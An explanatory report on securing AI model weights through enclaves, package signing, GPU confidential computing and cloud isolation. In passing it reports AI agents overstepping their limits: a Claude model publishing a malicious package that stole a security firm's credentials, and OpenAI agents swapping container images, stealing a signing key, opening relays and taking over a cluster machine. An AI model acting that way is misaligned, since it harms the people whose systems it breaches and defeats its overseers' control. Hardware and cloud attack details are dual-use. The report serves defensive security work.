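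A diode is inconvenient because the sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, and because staff have to work out in advance which packages a job will need. It also doesn't block harmful content travelling in the permitted direction. Logs need a diode pointing outwards, which would stop an intruder from sending commands in through the log collector. But at 10 gigabits per second, a 2 TB model could leave through that diode in under half an hour, so it still needs an egress limit. An enclave with one diode in each direction has a two-way connection again, although an intruder would find it more awkward to use.

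Before admitting the library, the laboratory can hold it in a staging area, as proposed in the SL5 draft for all outside data. Thiergart and colleagues propose that people review everything the automated screening quarantines, or a sample large enough to check that the screening works. This should catch known malware and obvious mistakes. According to the draft, however, the best available methods for detecting content designed to attack AI systems are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

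The screening system can also be compromised. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. A security company's scanner automatically installed the package to check it for malware, and the hidden code stole the company's credentials. The model then used them to get further into the company's systems. A laboratory's scanner should therefore run in a disposable sandbox that holds no useful credentials and has no connection to the enclave.

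Once the library passes review, the laboratory can sign it, and machines inside the enclave can reject any package or container image without a valid signature. This protects against a package service that delivers the wrong file. At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted container image with their own under the same name. A machine that checked signatures would have rejected the replacement, unless the agents could get it signed.

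A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe, and an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature unless the laboratory revokes it. Signatures are also reliable only if the signing key stays secret. OpenAI's agents stole a key that signed logins rather than software, but the theft shows what can happen when a service holds a key that other systems trust. That is another reason to keep the enclave's signing key on a separate system.

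The enclave should also have its own copy of each service, with credentials that work nowhere else. An intruder who takes over the research network's package service would then still have to break into the enclave's copy. The enclave should have its own secrets store too, because research machines have no reason to connect to a store that holds only the enclave's credentials.

Separate copies usually run the same software, though, so one flaw may expose them all. JFrog has fixed the flaws that OpenAI's agents found, but customers who run their own copies of Artifactory have to install the update themselves, and each additional copy is one more that somebody can forget to update. Delays are risky because attackers were reportedly exploiting another Artifactory flaw by September 2026, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Jobs within one segment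 can also still misuse the copy they share. Agents built their second message board without logging in, after OpenAI had already removed the shared credential from new jobs. Making the store read-only for jobs would close that channel.

Finally, the laboratory can set each service's network rules somewhere the service can't change them, such as on a separate firewall with its own administrators. Even an intruder with full control of the package service could then connect only to the destinations those rules allow. OpenAI's agents were able to create new public entry points to the company's network once they had the right cloud credentials. The company has since added controls to stop compromised services from changing their own boundaries.

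Fixed rules can fail if a destination they allow can be misused. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI job had permission to view web pages through a controlled cache. They used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face and reached other sites through the relay. A public package registry carries a similar risk because anyone with an account can upload files to it, as the Claude model did. A service that needs an internet connection is safer outside the enclave, sending reviewed files in through the diode and accepting no requests from the machines that hold the weights.

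## Encrypting weights while they are in use

An intruder who takes over a server inside the enclave may not need to break its storage encryption. Accelerators have to compute with the actual numbers, so the server decrypts the weights when it loads them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the weights are then normally readable in the server's memory and on the links between its chips. Anyone with enough control of the server can copy them, including an administrator or someone using an administrator's stolen login.

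Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes it as encrypting data while a computer processes it in memory. On current servers, the protected area is usually a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts all of this virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An administrator can still shut the virtual machine down but should not be able to read its contents.

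### How a server gets the key

Suppose an inference server needs a model's weights. The weight files are encrypted, and a separate key service holds the key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describe the main steps.

1. The server starts. Each piece of software checks the next one's signature before running it, and the GPU accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.
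2. The CPU takes a measurement of the confidential virtual machine. This is a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and any change to that software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The CPU signs the measurement. The GPU signs a report of its own, using a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. This signed evidence is the attestation.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved configurations.
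5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual answers.

The key service is now almost as valuable as the weights. Anyone who can edit its list of approved configurations can approve malicious software, so the service belongs inside the enclave, under the enclave's own administrators. NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks attestations, but relying on it would give the enclave one more connection to the outside, so checking attestations locally would be better.

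The key service should also refuse genuine machines whose NVIDIA GPUs are in developer mode. This mode keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which could reveal information about a running job.

### Protection on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The CPU can't protect the weights by itself. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads, reports that data in a GPU's memory has no hardware protection unless the GPU has its own confidential mode. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its Hopper generation. The CPU and GPU exchange data through a shared area of memory that holds only encrypted data. The GPU decrypts the data on arrival and blocks outside access to its protected memory. It also restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote repairs that otherwise gives technicians full access to the machine.

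Some accelerators cannot keep weights encrypted while they are in use. A paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two designs, one that uses an accelerator with built-in support for confidential computing and one that connects an accelerator without it to a protected environment on the CPU. The second design could leave the weights exposed in the accelerator's memory.

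Large models need several GPUs. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted, and NVIDIA says it left the encryption out to improve performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

Some models may not fit in the memory of eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, a Blackwell GPU, so eight hold about 1.5 TB. The 0.56 TB version of a trillion-parameter model would fit, but the 2 TB version would not. Bigger jobs have to run on several servers. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks RDMA between GPUs on different servers, so the data has to go through both servers' CPUs. They did not measure the delay this causes. Confidential computing on Blackwell therefore looks practical for serving many models, but there is little evidence that it could support a training run on thousands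 of accelerators.

A newer connection standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine. It needs support from every device involved, which Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet have.

NVIDIA's latest generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says it is in full production. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would hold 13 TB, so the 2 TB model would fit easily. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance", but this is a marketing claim, not a measurement.

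### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, both with and without the protection.

| Job | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software (72-billion-parameter model) | Usually under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software (8-billion-parameter model) | 34% to 39% |
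| Inference on four GPUs (229-billion-parameter model) | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, same model, short answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Part of the slowdown occurs because the hardware encrypts the command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command from the CPU to the GPU. In one test, a popular serving program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, adding more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can bundle the commands, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test. Standard software may also leave the GPU idle while each new token travels back to the CPU.

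Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes up 10% to 18% of the bandwidth, and software can't remove this overhead. Encryption slows training more because the GPUs exchange so much data. If the 10% to 13% increase in training time also held for a large cluster, a 90-day run would take 9 to 12 days longer.

Loading the weights is much slower too, although this happens only at start-up. For the 0.56 TB model, the measured transfer speeds imply a loading time of 7 to 20 seconds across eight GPUs, compared with less than two seconds without protection.

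In NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that figure. Even so, the slowdown in inference seems small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to leave protected models unencrypted in memory. The mode may be more of a nuisance for interpretability researchers, because it disables some tools for timing and profiling GPU code.

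### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even if the rest of the server is compromised. Accelerators should refuse the host access to their protected memory, and even an administrator should not be able to override this. They should store their keys where the host can't reach them, verify one another directly before exchanging data, and check the signatures on code themselves before running it. They also need protection against tampering, which could include erasing sensitive data when someone tries to open them.

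Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in a draft that there is no standard criterion for building a protected environment on an accelerator, and they list three gaps in current products.

Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA GPU.

Makers of commercial products also exclude some physical attacks from the protection they promise. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal for NVIDIA, including devices that tap the connection to a server's memory, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. But the CPU makers are responsible for protecting that memory, and they exclude attacks that use such devices.

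The third gap is that an attacker can combine approved operations. One approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might return part of memory as a job's results. Both are harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls their order could use them to return the weights. A signature on each operation would not prevent this.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the system doesn't have to trust the CPU, and the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The other is for a laboratory to combine many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, individually or together. This would not require a new chip, but it could make the software more complex. They leave open whether either remedy is feasible for training,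 inference or interpretability research.

New hardware security features take years to develop, so the draft urges laboratories to work with chipmakers during product design. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### Attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5.

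| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief or limited physical access to the motherboard and a module costing under €50 | Sensitive data in protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access and a low-cost interposer | Data protected by SGX, an older Intel technology |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment | Secret keys, including one that certifies Intel attestations |

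KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the attack bypasses the fixes that Intel and AMD made after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

The TEE.fail attack has the most serious consequences for key release. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the memory encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data in the same location always produces the same ciphertext. By watching for repeated patterns, they recovered the key that certifies attestations from a fully updated Intel processor, which let them sign false reports. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running jobs with no protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*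 (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

An attacker might not need physical access to the laboratory's servers. They could extract a key from a server they had bought, use it to forge a report, and request the model's key from the laboratory's key service. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would release the model's key. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a machine is or accepting only specific CPUs in known, secure places. An enclave can do both, because the laboratory knows which machines it has installed and can block all others from connecting to the key service. The attacker would also need to copy the encrypted weights past the egress limit.

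The chipmakers have no plans to fix these weaknesses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that interposer attacks are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on current CPUs with an update. AMD gave similar answers about TEE.fail and the Battering RAM research. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced fixes in December 2025 for a different attack that also requires physical access and was also officially out of scope.

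Guards, locked racks and supervised repairs are therefore the main defence against interposers. The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to be present in rooms that contain protected systems. That seems sensible, since a technician left alone with a server for a few minutes could install an interposer.

Software attacks are more worrying than physical ones for an enclave in a well-guarded building, because an intruder could carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The attack gave a malicious host full access to the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD servers and could forge their attestations. It required no physical access, and the researchers reported a 100% success rate.

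Chipmakers are more willing to fix software flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announced a fix for a flaw that let a malicious hypervisor interfere with a protected virtual machine. A key service can refuse to release keys to machines with outdated firmware, although this is less useful if the flaw also lets an attacker forge the machine's attestation report.

Chipmakers do not promise to prevent every leak. TDXRay, another research tool, lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses, without reading the contents. AMD's document of the same name, *TDXRay*, classes such techniques as known and out of scope for its own processors, and leaves it to software developers to write code that reveals less.

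### After an intruder takes over the host

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over one of the machines that a research cluster ran on. If an intruder did the same in an enclave, the network boundary would no longer protect the weights on that machine. The intruder could read them from memory unless confidential computing kept them encrypted there, and an attack like Fabricked could defeat that protection. Even with confidential computing, the intruder could stop the model from running, which NVIDIA doesn't claim to prevent.

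Encryption in use is therefore a valuable second layer only if controlling the host doesn't also give the intruder control of the key service.

Encryption also places no limits on the approved software itself, which has to read the weights to work. Attestation can confirm that the right inference program started, but a flaw in the program may let an intruder take control of it later. A researcher's approved experiment could also write the weights into its results folder. Both could happen with valid attestation and working encryption. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) warns that a protected environment may not be enough even with attestation, and calls for specific controls on the workload.

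A laboratory that runs its own data centre should probably prioritise code review and the egress limit over encryption in use, because they also help when an intruder misuses approved software. The case for encryption in use is stronger on rented machines, where another company's staff administer the hosts.

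## Enclaves on rented cloud infrastructure

AI laboratories rent many of their accelerators from hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers. The biggest three are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A laboratory that rents, known as a tenant, builds its enclave by configuring the provider's software. The provider owns the machines, employs the people who repair them and runs the control plane that applies the tenant's settings.

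### Building the enclave from settings

Suppose a laboratory wants to serve a 2 TB model from rented machines. It first opens a separate account (a "project" in Google Cloud or a "subscription" in Azure) for the enclave. Administrators of the research account then have no permissions in the enclave unless someone grants them.

Cloud storage normally has an address on the public internet. A private endpoint gives it an address inside the laboratory's virtual network, so the accelerators can load checkpoints without an internet connection. The laboratory also has to switch off the public address, because it may keep working after the private one is set up.

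Organisation-wide policies set limits that the administrators of a single account can't lift. For example, they can stop anyone in the enclave's account from making storage public or creating a machine with an internet address. On AWS, these policies don't apply to the management account at the top of the organisation, so the laboratory should use that account only to manage the organisation and let very few people log in to it.

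Cloud storage also creates a route out that a private data centre may not have. An intruder with permission to read a checkpoint may be able to tell the storage service to copy it into the intruder's own account. The provider moves the file across its internal network, so the copy never passes the laboratory's firewall or egress limit. A service perimeter refuses requests to move data to an account outside it, even if the login is valid. Google offers this as a single product, VPC Service Controls, while AWS tenants assemble it from several kinds of policy. Anthropic says it uses cloud policies of this type to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter.

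A dedicated host is a physical server that the provider reserves for one tenant, so no other customer's virtual machine runs on it. Providers usually rent the largest accelerator servers to one customer at a time anyway. The laboratory can also encrypt its files with a customer-managed key, so it decides who may use the key and can disable it.

The egress limit is harder to reproduce. The SL5 draft calls for a hardware cap, but a tenant can't install a slow link in the provider's data center and has to use a software setting instead.

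### How the provider's control plane could reach the weights

| Layer | What the tenant controls | What the provider controls | How this layer could expose the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The software inside its virtual machines | The host and its firmware | Someone who controls the host copies the weights from memory |
| Storage | Who may read each file | The servers that hold the files and enforce those rules | A fault or a changed rule lets an outsider read a checkpoint |
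| Identity | Its users and their permissions | The keys that sign logins and the code that checks them | The service accepts a forged login |
| Support access | Approval of some requests | Support staff and their internal tools | An engineer, or a thief with an engineer's login, opens the tenant's files |
| Key service | Who may use each key | The hardware that holds the keys and the code that checks permissions | The service decrypts for someone who has no right to the file |

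The laboratory writes the access rules for its model weights, but the cloud provider's software applies them at every step. When an inference server loads a checkpoint, the provider's identity service confirms which program is making the request. The storage service checks the program's permissions and sends a request to the key service, which decrypts the file's key. The storage service then decrypts the file and delivers it.

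A customer-managed key protects the weights less than its name suggests, because the key usually stays in the provider's hardware. It stops a thief who steals a disk from the data centre, but not one who can forge a login for the inference server, because the key service will decrypt the file as usual.

### What the providers promise

AWS makes the strongest claim, that its staff have no technical means of reading a customer's data on machines that use its Nitro system, and it has put that commitment in its service terms. Nitro moves networking, storage and management off the main processor and onto separate cards, leaving a small hypervisor that nobody can log in to. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. The review is useful evidence, but it is a weaker test than an attempt to break in. Nitro also covers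 virtual machines but not every other AWS service, and a thief with a forged login doesn't need an AWS employee's access.

Google Cloud relies more on records and approvals. Customers can see a log of when Google staff accessed their content, and can require Google to get their approval first, except in cases such as outages and legal demands. Google also offers confidential virtual machines. In 2022, NCC Group reviewed Confidential Space, a product that uses them, but did not review Google's control plane as a whole.

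Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a tenant approve or refuse a support engineer's request to see its data. Microsoft does not ask for approval in emergencies that fall outside its standard procedures, or when an engineer comes across data by accident while troubleshooting. Azure also offers confidential virtual machines, some with NVIDIA GPUs.

Auditors regularly certify all three providers against general security standards, but these certificates are weak evidence that the control plane is secure. Microsoft held these certificates in 2023, when intruders forged logins to its email service.

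### Attacks that are known to have happened

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key work for business email accounts too. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

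The forged tokens bypassed the victims' passwords and hardware keys, so the intrusion did not require a mistake by any of them. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that it paid extra for, and then told Microsoft.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in its 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automatic alternative. The board found that other large cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked, and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It has since moved the service that signs consumer logins onto confidential virtual machines, with the keys in protected hardware.

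Storm-0558 stole email, and there is no public evidence that it used the key to reach storage or accelerators. But a rented enclave depends on the same kind of signature, so a similar flaw in the login system for storage could expose a checkpoint even if the laboratory had set its permissions carefully.

In November 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in another part of Microsoft's cloud, Azure API Management. This gateway passes outside requests to a customer's own services and often holds the credentials for those services. Zorz (2026), in *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*, reports that the flaw was in the older "Classic" versions and gave attackers access to some management functions. Microsoft identified the problem on 18 November and fixed it the next day. Norway's National Security Authority confirmed that the victims included the energy companies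 Equinor and Skagerak Energi.

A customer again seems to have noticed the problem first. According to *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026), Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and helped to identify the flaw. Microsoft has not disclosed how many customers the flaw may have exposed.

Microsoft says the risk was to customers who had not used its recommended network integration or had kept secrets in the gateway instead of in its separate key vault. The fix left stolen credentials valid, so customers had to replace them. A laboratory that used such a gateway in front of its inference servers and kept a storage password in it might have given an intruder a way to reach the weights. The gateway only needs permission to send prompts to the model.

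The same month, attackers obtained customers' account details and their administrators' email addresses from Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service (Okunytė, 2026, *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data*). This is much less serious than a stolen signing key, but a list of administrators would help someone who wants to send them fake login pages.

### Flaws that researchers found

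Researchers have repeatedly found cross-tenant flaws, which let one customer of a cloud provider reach another's data. Microsoft reported no sign of malicious use in four such cases.

| Flaw | Date | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Found in August 2021 | Full access to the databases of several thousand Azure customers |
| Azurescape | Disclosed in September 2021 | Control of a cluster that ran other customers' containers |
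| Entra ID actor tokens (CVE-2025-55241) | Reported in July 2025 | Logging in as almost any user, including top administrators, of almost any organisation on Microsoft's public cloud |
| CosmosEscape | Reported in November 2025, disclosed in July 2026 | Read and write access to every database on the service |

The ChaosDB flaw affected Cosmos DB, a database service that Microsoft runs for its customers. A notebook feature for analysing data let the researchers reach other customers' database keys, and they reported unrestricted access to the data, according to Security Affairs' *ChaosDB, a Critical Cosmos DB flaw affected thousands of Microsoft Azure Customers* (2021). Microsoft told customers that accounts behind a firewall or a virtual network had extra protection from the flaw (Security Affairs, 2021).

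That protection failed against CosmosEscape, a later flaw in the same service. Wiz, the security company that found both flaws, explains in *CosmosEscape* that the gateway in front of the databases also enforced their network isolation, so an intruder who took over the gateway could open private databases directly. A private endpoint would not have protected a weight store from an equivalent flaw.

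The intruder could also have targeted a particular victim, because the service's master key could be used to list every account in a region or search for one organisation's databases, as SecurityWeek reports. According to Wiz, Microsoft's own databases were equally exposed, and other Microsoft products, including its identity service, depend on Cosmos DB, so a flaw there could affect them too.

Microsoft deployed a first fix within two days of the report and has since finished the repair. Lagonsin (2026) adds in *Microsoft fixes Cosmos DB flaw after data access risk* that the company found no evidence of customer impact. But disclosure came eight months after the report, and customers could do very little in the meantime. In InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026), the main lesson is how long it takes to remove a secret that a whole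 live service depends on.

Azurescape was a flaw in Azure Container Instances, which runs customers' containers on shared clusters. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks escaped from their own container and gained control of the cluster it ran on. A dedicated host is meant to prevent this kind of attack by running only one customer's containers.

The Entra flaw is the most worrying of the four for an enclave. Microsoft's services use actor tokens to act on a user's behalf when contacting each other. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that an old interface did not properly check which organisation such a token came from. With a token from his own test account, he could have posed as the top administrator of another company. Such an administrator can take control of the company's Azure subscriptions, including their storage. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days.

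Microsoft's finding that nobody had misused it is reassuring but not conclusive, because customers could not check for themselves. Reading data through the old interface left no record in their logs.

A third token failure came to light in September 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *16-year-old researcher breaks into Microsoft analytics service* that Titan, an internal Microsoft analytics service, accepted a token with no signature, which let a 16-year-old researcher reach employee records. Storm-0558's tokens had the wrong kind of signature, and Mollema's came from the wrong organisation. In all three cases, a service skipped part of a check that tenants cannot see or carry out themselves.

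That September, Microsoft also fixed a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for AI models. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, although *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody had observed any exploitation.

All these cases concern Microsoft, but they don't prove that its competitors are safe. In January 2022, Orca Security disclosed a flaw in AWS Glue, a data-processing service, that could have exposed other customers' data. Researchers may also have reasons to look harder at one company. Alphabet owns both Wiz (Claims Journal, *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure*, 2026) and Google, whose cloud competes with Azure. Microsoft has confirmed the flaw Wiz reported, though, so Wiz's ownership bears more on why it examined Microsoft than on whether the flaw is real.

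### One model in several clouds

A laboratory that sells its model through several clouds has to defend a copy in each. In February 2026, Anthropic was serving Claude Opus 4.6 through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure as well as directly to customers. It also ran a version of Claude for national security work in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

A thief needs only one of these copies. If each of four platforms had a 2% chance a year of losing the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be 7.8%. These figures are invented, but each added platform raises the total risk whatever the true numbers are. Copies in different regions of one cloud also add risk, though their risks are not independent, because a flaw in the provider's identity service could expose them all at once.

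The laboratory also has to write its rules separately for each cloud. AWS, Google and Microsoft use different policy languages, identity systems and logs, so staff can't copy a tested set of permissions from one to another. A team that knows AWS well may misjudge a default setting on Azure.

In some arrangements, the cloud provider rather than the developer runs the accounts that hold the weights. AWS does this on Bedrock, its service that sells access to models from several companies. It copies each model into accounts that the developers can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developers, but it also means a developer can't inspect the enclave around its own weights and has to rely on its contract and what AWS tells it.

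### The dispute over insiders at Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy, which promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams". Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two of these companies compete directly with Anthropic. A senior executive at one of them could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the servers. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

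He thought this was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He objected because he believed a specific promise should hold as written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its level 3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead thought Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because a May 2025 update excluded "sophisticated insiders".

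Habryka's reading, in which "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff, seems the more natural one. The policy that Anthropic published in that update defines the term in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the update explains the exclusion by referring to the small number of employees who might be capable of theft. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. However, the definition covers insiders who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights", which could describe the staff who run a provider's data centres.

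The policy also excludes about ten non-state groups that have "state-level resourcing or backing" and can develop attacks using previously unknown flaws. This exclusion might cover the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have the resources, but Habryka replied that a team with physical access wouldn't need such an attack.

Karnofsky later narrowed his position. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and he wasn't sure why the text was worded more broadly. On that reading, the standard covers the threat from a provider's technician who can touch a server but has no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

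The argument then moved from the wording to the hardware. Another participant pointed to AWS's Nitro system and argued that physical access to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of attacking it successfully, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference describes protections that data centres had not generally adopted. The interposer attacks of 2025 support his general point, but they don't show that anyone could extract weights from the servers Anthropic uses, and outsiders have no way to find out whether anyone could.

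Anthropic (2026) replaced the disputed policy with version 3.0 in February. In a risk report published that month, Anthropic still claims protection against most corporate espionage and excludes anyone with access to systems that process weights. It does not say whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Karnofsky had said he would argue for a clarification, which would take one sentence.

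### Customer-held keys, confidential computing and owned data centres

A laboratory can keep its encryption keys outside the cloud. AWS and Google let customers connect their own key service, and the provider must send that service a request whenever it needs to unlock a file's key. The laboratory can refuse a request or cut off all access at once, which makes this a good protection for archived checkpoints. But the laboratory has to release the key whenever a model starts, and the weights are then in the memory of the provider's machines. If the key service fails, jobs can't load their checkpoints.

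Confidential computing protects the weights in memory, and works best when the laboratory's own key service checks the attestation. Somebody with a forged login could then copy the encrypted file but could not get the key to open it. This would be a strong defense against an attack like Storm-0558's.

Confidential computing offers weaker protection against the provider itself, whose technicians have the physical access that interposer attacks require. The laboratory also depends on the provider to tell it where its approved processors are and who has opened the servers. For large training runs, confidential computing remains of doubtful use.

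Contracts can cover part of the remaining risk. For models that it hosts with foreign partners, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access without its direct approval, and says it will assess the risks of each new model before deployment. Such terms make unauthorised access a clear breach, but they don't prevent a technician from trying.

Owning the data centre removes the provider's control plane. The laboratory can install a hardware egress limit, choose its own guards and keep its login system separate from everybody else's. It also has to do the work the provider used to do, including firmware updates and supervised repairs, and a young company may do this worse than AWS or Google. A mistake in its own control plane would be as dangerous as one in Microsoft's, and fewer outside researchers would be looking for it.

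Owning a site also doesn't protect copies of the weights that the laboratory sends elsewhere. If it trains a model in its own building and then sells access through three clouds, the weights are in those clouds from the day of release. The best arrangement is probably to use the owned site for training and unreleased models, and to protect the copies on rented machines with customer-held keys and confidential computing.

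## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

A laboratory's customers can't inspect the boundary around its weights, so they have to rely on what it publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described parts of their defences, but not in enough detail for an outsider to map the network segment that holds the weights and every connection into or out of it. The documents also mix finished controls with planned ones, and the older documents may describe systems that no longer exist.

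### OpenAI's earlier design

OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a research network that ran on Kubernetes, a widely used orchestration system. Each job received only the permissions it needed and could contact outside destinations only if they were on an approved list. OpenAI kept the list short by using private links, which connect to a cloud service without going over the internet. Some higher-risk tasks ran under gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a container and its host's operating system.

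OpenAI gave unreleased weights more protection. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, access required approval from several people, and OpenAI used private links, restrictions on outbound traffic and undisclosed detection methods. The list of approved destinations did not limit how much data could leave. These measures resemble a narrow enclave around storage, but it is unclear whether the accelerators were behind the same boundary.

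In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six further measures: trusted computing for accelerators, stronger isolation of networks and cloud tenants, better physical security in data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and more work on resilience and security research. The first would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised accelerator. The list was OpenAI's view of what the industry would need for advanced AI, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had built any of these measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI started from the premise that models have to be online to be useful, which exposes them to attack.

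In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure to isolate critical data, added fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratory areas and adopted a "deny-by-default" approach to internet connections. OpenAI had already described default-deny rules for outbound traffic a year earlier, so the last measure may not have been new. The air gap would matter more, but the article is a press report rather than an OpenAI publication, and it doesn't identify the isolated data.

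### OpenAI's redesign after July 2026

The 2024 rules blocked direct connections to the internet, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached it through a package service the rules allowed. OpenAI then paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time.

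The new design assumes that an attacker may already control any single job, service or machine. For example, if an agent writes a program during a cybersecurity test, the program has to run in a virtual-machine sandbox, which separates it from the host. The sandbox and the cluster's own infrastructure independently restrict the program's network connections. If the program needs something from the web, it can use only a cached service that OpenAI approves for specific tasks. Intrusion detection and alarms for unusual data volumes cover the remaining connections.

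OpenAI also wants to prevent a job or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, so an agent that took over a package service should not be able to open a new route out.

OpenAI lists all of this under "Changes made" in its August 2026 technical report on the incident, but describes some of the changes as complete and others as unfinished.

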